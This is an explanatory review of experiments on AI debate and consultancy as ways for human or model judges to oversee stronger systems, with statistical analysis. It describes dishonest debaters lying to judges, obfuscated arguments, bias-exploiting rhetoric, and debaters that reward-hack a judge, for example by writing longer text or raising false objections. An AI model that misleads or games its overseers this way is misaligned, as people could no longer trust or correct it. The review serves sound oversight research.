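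Their detailed count shows why doubting the assistant did not help overall. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the assistant had originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But the overall accuracy implies that people also rejected about 100 of the assistant's 576 correct answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, people did not have to catch an error, because the assistant supported the correct answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both, though a system that lied consistently would leave fewer contradictions to find.

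Recchia and colleagues also questioned a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions testing factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy is sensible but works only while people know things the model doesn't. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because people may have talked longer about questions they found harder. It also doesn't explain why people using the model did well on QuALITY questions.

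For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and gave them far more time. Each answered 48 questions, read GPT-4's reasoned answer to each one, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten other people who did the research without any AI answer scored 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who read GPT-4's answers.

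On average, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and think people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. That is plausible, but web searches may also mislead everyone on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how people who never saw GPT-4's answer did on those questions.

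Neither experiment included a full debate with rebuttals, so they don't show that debate would fail against an AI system people already trust. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method beat judges who read a frontier model's argument for its own preferred answer. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because they assigned the consultant its answer.

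## Why are results from human judges so noisy?

Results from human judges are noisy mainly because the experiments are small. With 100 or 150 verdicts per condition, chance can easily shift the difference between debate and consultancy by five or ten percentage points. Judges also differ in skill, and each research group recruited, paid and trained its judges differently. A larger sample would measure these differences more precisely but wouldn't remove them.

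### How far chance can move a result

Suppose judges are right with probability $p$, and researchers collect $n$ separate verdicts. The measured accuracy will typically miss $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is the standard error. For a difference between two groups, the two errors combine:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference.

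In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the percentages and the breakdown of errors imply 130 correct verdicts in 154 human debates and 71 in 96 human consultancies. So

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{154} + \frac{0.740 \times 0.260}{96}} \approx 0.053.$$

The difference is 10.5 points, and the interval runs from about 0 to 21. The data therefore fit almost anything from no advantage for debate to a very large one. (The reported p-value of 0.04 looks slightly better than an interval that touches zero. This is because the usual test assumes that accuracy is really the same in both conditions, which gives a slightly smaller standard error.)

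Very few verdicts separate this result from a non-significant one:

| Correct debates (of 154) | Correct consultancies (of 96) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 71 | 11.8 points | 0.02 |
| 130 (actual) | 71 (actual) | 10.5 points | 0.04 |
| 129 | 71 | 9.8 points | 0.06 |
| 128 | 71 | 9.2 points | 0.08 |
| 129 | 72 | 8.8 points | 0.09 |

Changing the verdict in one debate could raise the p-value above 0.05. An appendix to the paper lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and if the extra one ended in a wrong verdict, the p-value would be 0.056. The original figures give a p-value of 0.06 with a continuity correction, a common adjustment for counts like these.

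None of this changes the evidence much, since 9.2 points and 10.5 points are nearly the same estimate, but it does mean that whether the p-value fell above or below 0.05 deserves little weight.

Samples this small can also exaggerate an effect. With 154 and 96 verdicts, a measured difference must be about ten points or more to be statistically significant. If debate's true advantage were five points, researchers would usually miss it, and when they did detect it, they would report an advantage at least twice as large as the real one.

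To plan a study, researchers can work backwards from the difference they want to detect. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power), each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

verdicts. For 84% against 74%, this is about 256 per condition, or 512 in total. Michael and colleagues had 250 in total, which gave them roughly a 46% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. A repeat of the same size would therefore fail about half the time even if their estimate were exactly right. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. For 84% against 79%, each condition needs about 940 verdicts.

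The same arithmetic makes their GPT-4 result look less negative. Debate did two points worse than consultancy, but with 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +10 points. That range just about includes an advantage as large as the one debate had when human experts were arguing.

### How much judges differ

To separate skill from luck, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, so called because it combines fixed differences between conditions with random differences between people. The probability that judge $j$ is right in setting $s$ is

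$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + u_{sj})}}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the accuracy of a typical judge in human debates, and $\beta_s$ moves it up or down for the other settings. The judge's general skill is $u_j$, and $u_{sj}$ is how much better or worse that judge is in a particular setting. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve.

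For human debates, $\beta_0$ is 1.8 and the variance of $u_j$ is 0.2, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. A judge one standard deviation below average has a total of 1.35 in the exponent, which gives an accuracy of 79%. A judge one standard deviation above average has 2.25, which gives 90%. About two thirds of judges should fall between these figures. The published coefficients give wider ranges in the other settings:

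| Setting | One SD below average | Typical judge | One SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The model's design partly explains why a judge's skill seems to matter less in debates between people. The model uses human debate as the reference setting and can only add variance for the other settings, so human debate could not have come out with a wider range than the others.

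The size of the range for GPT-4 consultancy is more informative. Some judges may have learned how to catch GPT-4 lying while others had not, which would fit the advice judges exchanged in feedback sessions. But the estimate is rough, because up to 19 judges shared 76 consultancies, or only about four each.

Each person judged too few debates for individual records to be reliable. If the 19 participants had shared the 154 debates evenly, each would have judged about eight, and a judge of average skill would get all eight right about a quarter of the time. The two best judges had stronger records, with no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. But they were singled out only after the results were known, so some of their success was probably luck.

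In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, each worker judged in three conditions, and those who did well in one tended to do well in the others. The correlation was 0.43 between judging with the story alone and judging with arguments as well, but only 0.15 between the two conditions that included quotations. Even at the highest correlation, accuracy in one condition accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in another. Some of the remaining variation is luck, because the analysis included workers with as few as ten tasks in a condition, and accuracy over ten tasks has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

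### Why 154 debates are worth fewer than 154

The standard error formula assumes that every verdict is independent. Two verdicts by the same judge are not, because a good judge tends to get both right. When each judge gives $m$ verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With eight debates per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.35, so the 154 debates provide as much information about accuracy as $154/1.35 \approx 114$ debates that each had a different judge.

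The correlation of 0.05 is assumed and may be slightly pessimistic. The spread of judges in the mixed-effects model implies about 0.02 for human debates, in which case the 154 debates would provide as much information as about 135 independent ones. But the workload was uneven, with the two best judges averaging 18 debates each, and this reduces the effective sample size further.

The loss is greatest when different people judge each condition. If the same people judge both, a good judge raises both accuracies and the difference between them changes little. This may be why the p-value for human debate against human consultancy moved only from 0.04 to 0.0487 when Michael and colleagues allowed for judges' skill. But verdicts are also clustered because the same debaters argued many of the cases and there were nearly three human debates per story. The model accounts for neither, so the true uncertainty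 is probably a little larger than either p-value implies.

Carro and colleagues avoided clustering by judge because each person read only one debate or questioned only one consultant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 judges took part in 896 sessions, about 13 each. The same correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1.6. The design effect might be higher for COVID-19 claims, because a judge's general opinions could affect many answers in the same direction.

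### How much the study designs differ

The research groups made different choices about almost everything a judge experiences:

| Study | Judges | Pay | Selection or training | Feedback | Time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 workers from Mechanical Turk | $0.15 per task, plus $0.40 if right | Short reading test, which 249 of 400 people passed | After every question | 90 seconds | Story; story and quotations |
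| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 freelancers from Upwork | Bonus if right, deduction if wrong | Best half of 32 in a pilot | After every question | 5 minutes per verdict | Story and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, who also debated | Hourly, with a leaderboard | Long practice as debaters and judges | After every session, plus group reviews | No limit, small penalty per extra round | Consultancy |
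| Khan and colleagues | 21 people from Pareto | $35 an hour | Training, then selection from 30 | None after training | Three rounds | Consultancy; question alone |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 people from Prolific | – | Selection by views on COVID-19 | – | Three rounds | Consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people from Prolific, one session each | £10 to £20 an hour on average | Attention check | – | Three rounds | Own earlier answer; consultancy |

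The two 2022 experiments give an idea of how much such choices matter. In the single-turn experiment, workers who received feedback after every question improved by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. That may not sound like much, but it is as large as most of the effects the experiment was looking for. (The workers rotated through the conditions in a balanced order, so practice did not favour any one of them.)

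When judges had the story and quotations but no arguments, the workers in the first experiment were right about 73% of the time, and the freelancers in the second were right on about 81% of the questions they chose to answer. This eight-point gap comes from differences in the judges and their working conditions, not from debate. The freelancers had passed a tougher selection process, had more time and could abstain when unsure.

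For this reason, it makes little sense to compare the accuracy of debate in one study with its accuracy in another. The difference between debate and consultancy within a study is a better guide, since most features of the design affect both:

| Trial | Debate | Consultancy | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 84% | 74% | +10 | 0 to +21 |
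| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 | −15 to +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | +10 | +5 to +15 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70% | 60% | +10 | +4 to +16 |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | +9 | −6 to +24 |

Judges' accuracy in debate ranges from 58% to 88%, which is too wide to be due to chance. Judging verified quotations from a story is a very different task from judging claims about mirror molecules.

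But the differences between debate and consultancy are surprisingly similar, with one possible exception. By a standard test (Cochran's Q), the five differences vary no more than expected from chance alone (p ≈ 0.5). The GPT-4 result from 2023 and the later result from Khan and colleagues are 12 points apart, but that gap has a p-value of about 0.08, so the two results may not conflict.

These intervals are calculated as if every verdict were independent, so they are somewhat too narrow for the studies in which the same people judged more than once. A test on five trials could also miss real differences of several points. The comparison leaves out the 2022 experiments because they had no consultant, and a larger sample would not have made them comparable.

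### Are human judges noisier than models?

Samples are small because experiments with human judges take a long time. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from their first pilots to final results. They collected 413 sessions in seven months, and at that pace the 512 sessions needed for 80% power would have taken almost nine months.

Model debaters make this much cheaper, since nobody has to be paid to read a story and write speeches, but the judges must still be paid. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in over 1,000 hours of work, or at least nine minutes each. At $35 an hour, that comes to more than $35,000.

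Model judges remove most of the remaining cost. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model judgments but only 507 human ones. Human studies are noisier because they have fewer verdicts. A single human verdict has the same variance as one from an equally accurate model, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. A person and a model that are both right 84% of the time therefore give equally noisy results over 154 independent verdicts.

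Extra model verdicts also add less than their number suggests, because they may not be independent. If $n$ copies of a model judge the same debate, and the correlation between their verdicts is $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, no number of copies is worth more than two judges. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives almost the same output every time. Repeating a verdict at that setting adds practically nothing, since a model that misreads a debate once will misread it again.

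The number of questions also limits what the results can show. The 75,000 judgments all concern the same 100 pairs of statements, which Carro and colleagues turned into 200 debates by swapping the order of the arguments. Running the models more times would measure their performance on those pairs more precisely, but not their performance on others.

The choice of model adds uncertainty that a confidence interval for a single model doesn't include. When models were assigned no beliefs, their accuracy after the same debates ranged from 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this range is unsurprising because the models differ greatly in size and knowledge.

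Results can also differ between similar models. When Carro and colleagues gave half of the judges a true general belief and half a false one, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50% to 60%, a highly significant gain. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%. If the researchers had tested only one model, they could have reported either a clear benefit or none, depending on which one they used.

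The comparison with consultancy may also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, without assigned beliefs, fell from 84% to 77% after consultancies and from 85% to 79% after debates. Debate had no significant advantage over consultancy with that judge, but GPT-4-Turbo did 22 points better with debate in the trial by Khan and colleagues. The tasks also differed, so the choice of judge is only one possible reason for the different results.

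Carro and colleagues also tested whether larger panels of one model help. Majority votes of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for three copies. This small gain is only weak evidence that the copies shared their errors, because the researchers had assigned a false belief to the majority in half of the panels, which kept individual accuracy close to 50%. At 50%, voting wouldn't help even if the judges were completely independent.

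Human judges vary too, but a study with 50 or 100 of them samples that variation, so the standard error can reflect it. A study with one model judge doesn't sample the variation between models, so its result can have a very small margin of error and still change completely with a different model.

### What would reduce the noise?

Collecting more verdicts reduces the noise slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. Adding judges helps more than giving each judge more debates. For example, if 19 judges each judge eight debates and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the results are about as precise as 113 independent verdicts would give. Doubling each judge's workload raises this to 174, while doubling the number of judges raises it to 225 for the same total number of debates, though each new judge needs recruiting and perhaps training.

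Researchers also need a sample large enough to detect the difference they care about. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people across their five conditions, but they planned for what statisticians call a medium effect. Between two groups with accuracy near 50%, this means a difference of about 25 percentage points, much larger than any advantage of debate over consultancy in these studies. They ended up with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, which gave them only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. A study of whether accuracy rises with the strength of the debaters would need even more judges.

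Selecting good judges reduces the differences between them. For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues screened applicants using two short writing samples, partly because the judging task "generates such noisy data", and then kept the half who did best in a pilot. Higher accuracy also reduces chance variation, since the variance of a single judgment, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.21 at 70% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%. But the results then apply to selected judges, who may need debate less than other people do. Some judges will also pass a short pilot partly by luck, and their later accuracy will tend to be lower.

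Paired designs are probably the best value. If the same people answer before and after a debate, with $b$ of them switching from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the study by Carro and colleagues, 92 judges read a debate alone, and 19 of them switched to the right answer while 4 switched to the wrong one. The standard error of the change in accuracy is 4.9 points. Comparing two separate groups of 92 people with the same accuracies would have given a standard error of 7.3 points. Each group would have needed about 200 people to match the precision of testing the same judges twice.

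Pairing isn't always possible. A person who has judged a debate about a story knows too much to judge a consultancy about it afterwards, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Researchers can instead have the same people judge different questions in each condition, as Parrish and colleagues did in the single-turn experiment. This cancels differences in the judges' skill but not in the questions' difficulty. Researchers can account for difficulty too by using every question in every condition, with different judges in each.

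Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their sample size, exclusions and main test before collecting data, addresses a different source of error. It settles these choices before anyone knows which ones give the better result. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where too many people in a condition held the true or the false general belief, they removed some at random. These rules are reasonable, but so are others, and with results this close to the threshold, the choice could decide whether a difference is significant. The 2023 result, for example, has a p-value of 0.04 or 0.06 depending on the test.

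However, it would not make a small study more precise, and it is poorly suited to a method that is still changing. Michael and colleagues developed consultancy only partway through collecting their data. Khan and colleagues got some of the same protection by spending five weeks trying out formats on seven batches of questions, then running the main test on questions they had set aside.

A developer who uses debate can also discard the verdicts that judges were unsure about. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 61% across the debate judges they pooled for this analysis, and 75% for verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of verdicts met that standard, which left nearly three quarters of the questions without a usable answer and made the standard error about 1.7 times as large. How well this works depends on the judges' calibration. In the human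 debates of 2023, keeping only verdicts with at least 95% confidence would have raised accuracy only from 84% to 88%.

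## Do stronger debaters make human judges more accurate?

Stronger debaters may make human judges more accurate, but no experiment has yet tested this properly. Most of the evidence for the scaling claim, that judges become more accurate under a protocol as the debaters become more capable, comes from studies that used a language model as the judge. The claim matters because AI systems keep improving, while people's ability to check answers does not. If it holds, people could keep supervising systems that are increasingly more capable than they are. Otherwise, good results with today's models are a poor guide to how later ones will do.

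### The case for the claim

An honest debater who understands the material better is more likely to find the evidence that settles the question. Honest debaters often failed to find that evidence in the debates that human judges got wrong, both in 2023 and in the later trial by Khan and colleagues. A stronger opponent also catches more lies, so a dishonest debater can safely say less.

In consultancy, there is no opponent to catch the consultant's lies, so a stronger consultant should be more helpful when right and more misleading when wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore expect greater skill to raise judges' accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy.

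Extra ability helps the dishonest debater too. If the ratings of both debaters go up by 100 points, each is as likely to win as before, and the judge is no more accurate. Stronger debaters therefore make judges more accurate only if the extra ability helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Earlier work on written critiques does not settle whether it does. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

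### Human debaters compared with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues offer their own results as evidence, treating skilled human debaters as more capable than GPT-4. When people took GPT-4's place, judges' accuracy in debate rose from 78% to 84%, while in consultancy it fell from 80% to 74%. This is the pattern they expected. Its size is the difference between the two changes:

$$(84 - 78) - (74 - 80) = 12 \text{ points}$$

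Each of the four percentages has its own sampling error, and the standard error of the result combines them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{154} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{87} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{96} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{76}} \approx 0.083$$

The standard error is about 8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +28 points, and the p-value is about 0.15. The separate changes are even less certain, with p-values of about 0.26 for the rise in debate and 0.35 for the fall in consultancy. Chance could easily have produced this pattern. The researchers had 413 sessions in total, but they would have needed more than 1,400, or about 360 in each of the four settings, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point difference.

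People and GPT-4 are also different kinds of debater, rather than stronger and weaker versions of the same kind, and more sessions would not solve that problem. The human debaters quoted more of the story, answered each other more directly and lied far better. Any of these differences could have changed the judges' accuracy.

In consultancy, better lies lowered judges' accuracy more than better honest arguments raised it. When people replaced GPT-4 as the consultants, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% with dishonest consultants and rose from 74% to about 88% with honest ones (assuming that half of the human consultants were honest). A developer could make GPT-4 a better liar without making it more knowledgeable, and accuracy in consultancy would probably fall in much the same way.

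Later human trials add little evidence on this question. Khan and colleagues also compared different models, and their judges' accuracy did not clearly rise as the researchers selected arguments more heavily for persuasiveness. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used only one debater, Claude Opus 4.5, so they could not compare stronger and weaker ones. Their judges were the least accurate after debate of any in these studies, even though Claude Opus 4.5 is by far the most capable of the debaters, but the questions and judges differ too much between studies for a trend across them to mean much.

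### What studies with model judges found

Researchers can vary the debaters much more freely when the judge is a model. Khan and colleagues had found that model judges became more accurate as the debaters' persuasiveness ratings rose, but they had tested this only on QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on a wider range of tasks. They used five debaters, ranging from the small open model Gemma 7B to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro using the best of four arguments it generated. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge.

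When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate. On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which involved no hidden text, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little. The honest side had an advantage with every debater, but unlike in Khan and colleagues' results, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' strength. Choosing the best of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the results a weakly positive sign.

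This is probably because a judge without the text depends on the debaters for evidence, so a debater who finds better quotations helps. A judge who can see everything needs help with reasoning, and the stronger debaters in this study did not provide much more of it. If that is right, hidden-text experiments may exaggerate how much debate will improve on other tasks.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated each model both as a judge and as a debater trying to mislead a judge, then compared the two ratings with the model's general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better or worse as debaters.

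Engels and colleagues find this promising, because stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judges. But the result doesn't support the scaling claim, under which judges should become harder to mislead as debaters improve. The flat debater ratings suggest debater strength made no difference. The judges improved because they were better models, and human judges won't improve that way. Results were similar on QuALITY and a logic dataset, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, debater and judge ratings were both mostly flat.

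They also estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. If the final model is 400 rating points above the first (enough to win 91% of direct contests), the chance that every step succeeds is 51.7% with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% with the three other oversight games they studied. Success becomes less likely in all four games as the final model gets stronger. These figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, not observed, and the first overseer is a model, not a person.

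### When a stronger critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked more closely at what a judge needs from a debater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker judge sees the problem and all the arguments, then marks the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only from the proposer.

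They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores poorly even if most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
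| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. A debater's lead over the judge at solving problems does not explain the pattern. Debate helped with the larger Qwen debater, which led the judge by 8.5 percentage points, but did not help with the smaller one, which led by 13.2 points.

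According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic to read. Elasky and colleagues regard this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

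If the rule also holds for people, raising the debaters' general ability won't be enough to make judges more accurate. The critic must get better at spotting errors and be able to point to something the judge can check. A judge who can run code can test it on the critic's example, but a lay judge who hears that a cited experiment used the wrong control group may have to take the critic's word for it.

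### Why human judges may follow a different curve

A model judge's rating of a debater depends on more than debating skill. Both Gemini judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that the judges preferred text from their own family of models. If so, part of the apparent effect of stronger debaters could come from this preference, which human judges would not share.

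Models may also be unusually poor judges for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues found that letting judges reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them worse. They suspect that a weak judge relies on its own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. More practice at judging could therefore change a model's curve considerably.

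Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge, but not too much stronger. Among their judges, the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability to learn much. But their human judges were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved after debates. The explanation can be right only if people follow arguments better than small models that know about as little. Carro and colleagues call it tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

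So human accuracy could rise more steeply than a model's, more slowly, or not at all. Model judges are still the right ones to study if developers use them as supervisors, which is realistic because models are much cheaper than people.

### What happens when debaters train to win

In studies so far, researchers have mostly prompted existing models to debate or picked the best of several arguments. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training puts far more pressure on a judge. A debater rewarded for each win will repeat whatever wins, whether that is presenting good evidence or exploiting a weakness in the judge.

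Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY in 2024 by having a model argue against copies of itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the resulting improvement in judge accuracy at about 4%, which it describes as modest. The judge was a model that Arnesen's team had trained for the task, so the result fits the scaling claim but doesn't show that human judges would have improved too.

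Two groups later trained debaters on mathematics problems, where they could check the judge's verdicts against known answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces human raters. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well.

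One copy of a Gemini model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another copy, called Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, whose abilities stayed fixed throughout training, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it judged the answer correct six times, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. In the comparison condition, the judge saw Alice's solution without criticism.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell, because Alice was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up. At their best, Alice's solutions were right 74.7% of the time with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with the answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed

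$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. On a task without an answer key, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop.

This is good news for debate as a training method, because the judge would have become less accurate without it. But it doesn't quite match the scaling claim, since the judge did not become more accurate as the debaters grew stronger during training.

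The result also depended on rules that restrained the critic. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a tight limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

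Another of their experiments suggests that the judge may limit how well debate works more than the debaters do. They first used the answer key to train Bob to judge Alice's solutions, and he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately. They then trained him to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and progress was slow. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. A debater that knows the truth may still be unable to convince the judge of it, in which case making the debater more knowledgeable won't help much.

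The results were more encouraging when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Bob often won by bluffing, but letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge, where the reply had made no difference. An extra round may therefore help more when the judge can't check the answer alone, as is usually the case when a person judges a debate.

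Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026. Alice's counterpart again solved more problems after training, but the critic learned to win with false objections, and the exploitation grew worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the easier problems in that experiment. The starting model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This explanation may well be right, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

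In another 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues cite, Gould and colleagues repeatedly selected the best arguments as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little. Similarly, in experiments with human judges, there is clearer evidence that having an informed opponent helps than that improving the opponent helps further.

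None of these experiments had human judges. A trained debater might find it harder to exploit a person, who can notice a trick and become suspicious, than a model with fixed abilities, which will be fooled by the same trick every time. But people also have weaknesses, and a developer who trains debaters against a model judge would learn little about those weaknesses.

### Could the trend reverse?

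Obfuscated arguments are the most serious theoretical reason to think stronger debaters could make judges less accurate. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into 100 difficult claims, one of which is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, so at least one claim must be false, but can't tell which. Picking one at random would expose the error 1 time in 100. The judge sees the honest debater reject the whole argument without being able to show where it fails.

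*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) credits work by Barnes in 2020 with identifying the problem, and notes that it arose naturally in practice. Greater ability doesn't obviously solve it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than creating the parts. If so, extra ability could help the dishonest debater more than the honest one, contrary to what the scaling claim requires.

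Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules. The honest debater no longer has to choose which claim to attack. Instead, this debater acts as an estimator and gives each claim a probability of being true. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a 99% chance. If the conclusion needs all 100 and their errors are independent, its probability is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

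The estimator has expressed well-founded doubt without locating the error. To defend the conclusion, the other debater, called the prover, has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which is hard if nearly all of them are reasonable.

The weakness of this solution is that the same doubt would defeat an honest argument with 100 essential steps, all of them true. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. An honest debater would need to find such an argument, and one may not always exist.

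*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers another way around the problem. Its protocol requires the opponent to understand an argument's structure well enough to pick parts that strongly affect the conclusion, but not to know which parts are false. Both protocols are theoretical, and their rules are more complicated than those in any experiment with human judges so far.

#### Persuasive arguments for false answers

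Stronger models may also get better at persuading people without getting better at informing them. Carro and colleagues cite 2024 research by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, in which newer and larger versions of Claude were more persuasive. In that research, people read an unanswered argument for one side, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. The honest side in a debate can use the same skill, so the research doesn't show that two equally persuasive debaters would mislead a judge.

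Presentation can still sway judges when a debater has an opponent, however. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates between language models about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote only one side's arguments, in a style meant to exploit a common bias. The rewritten side defended the correct answer in some debates and an incorrect one in others.

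The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If only the dishonest debater used this style, a judge who would otherwise be right 80% of the time might be right only about 71%. If both debaters used it equally well, the effects could cancel out, but the experiment did not test that.

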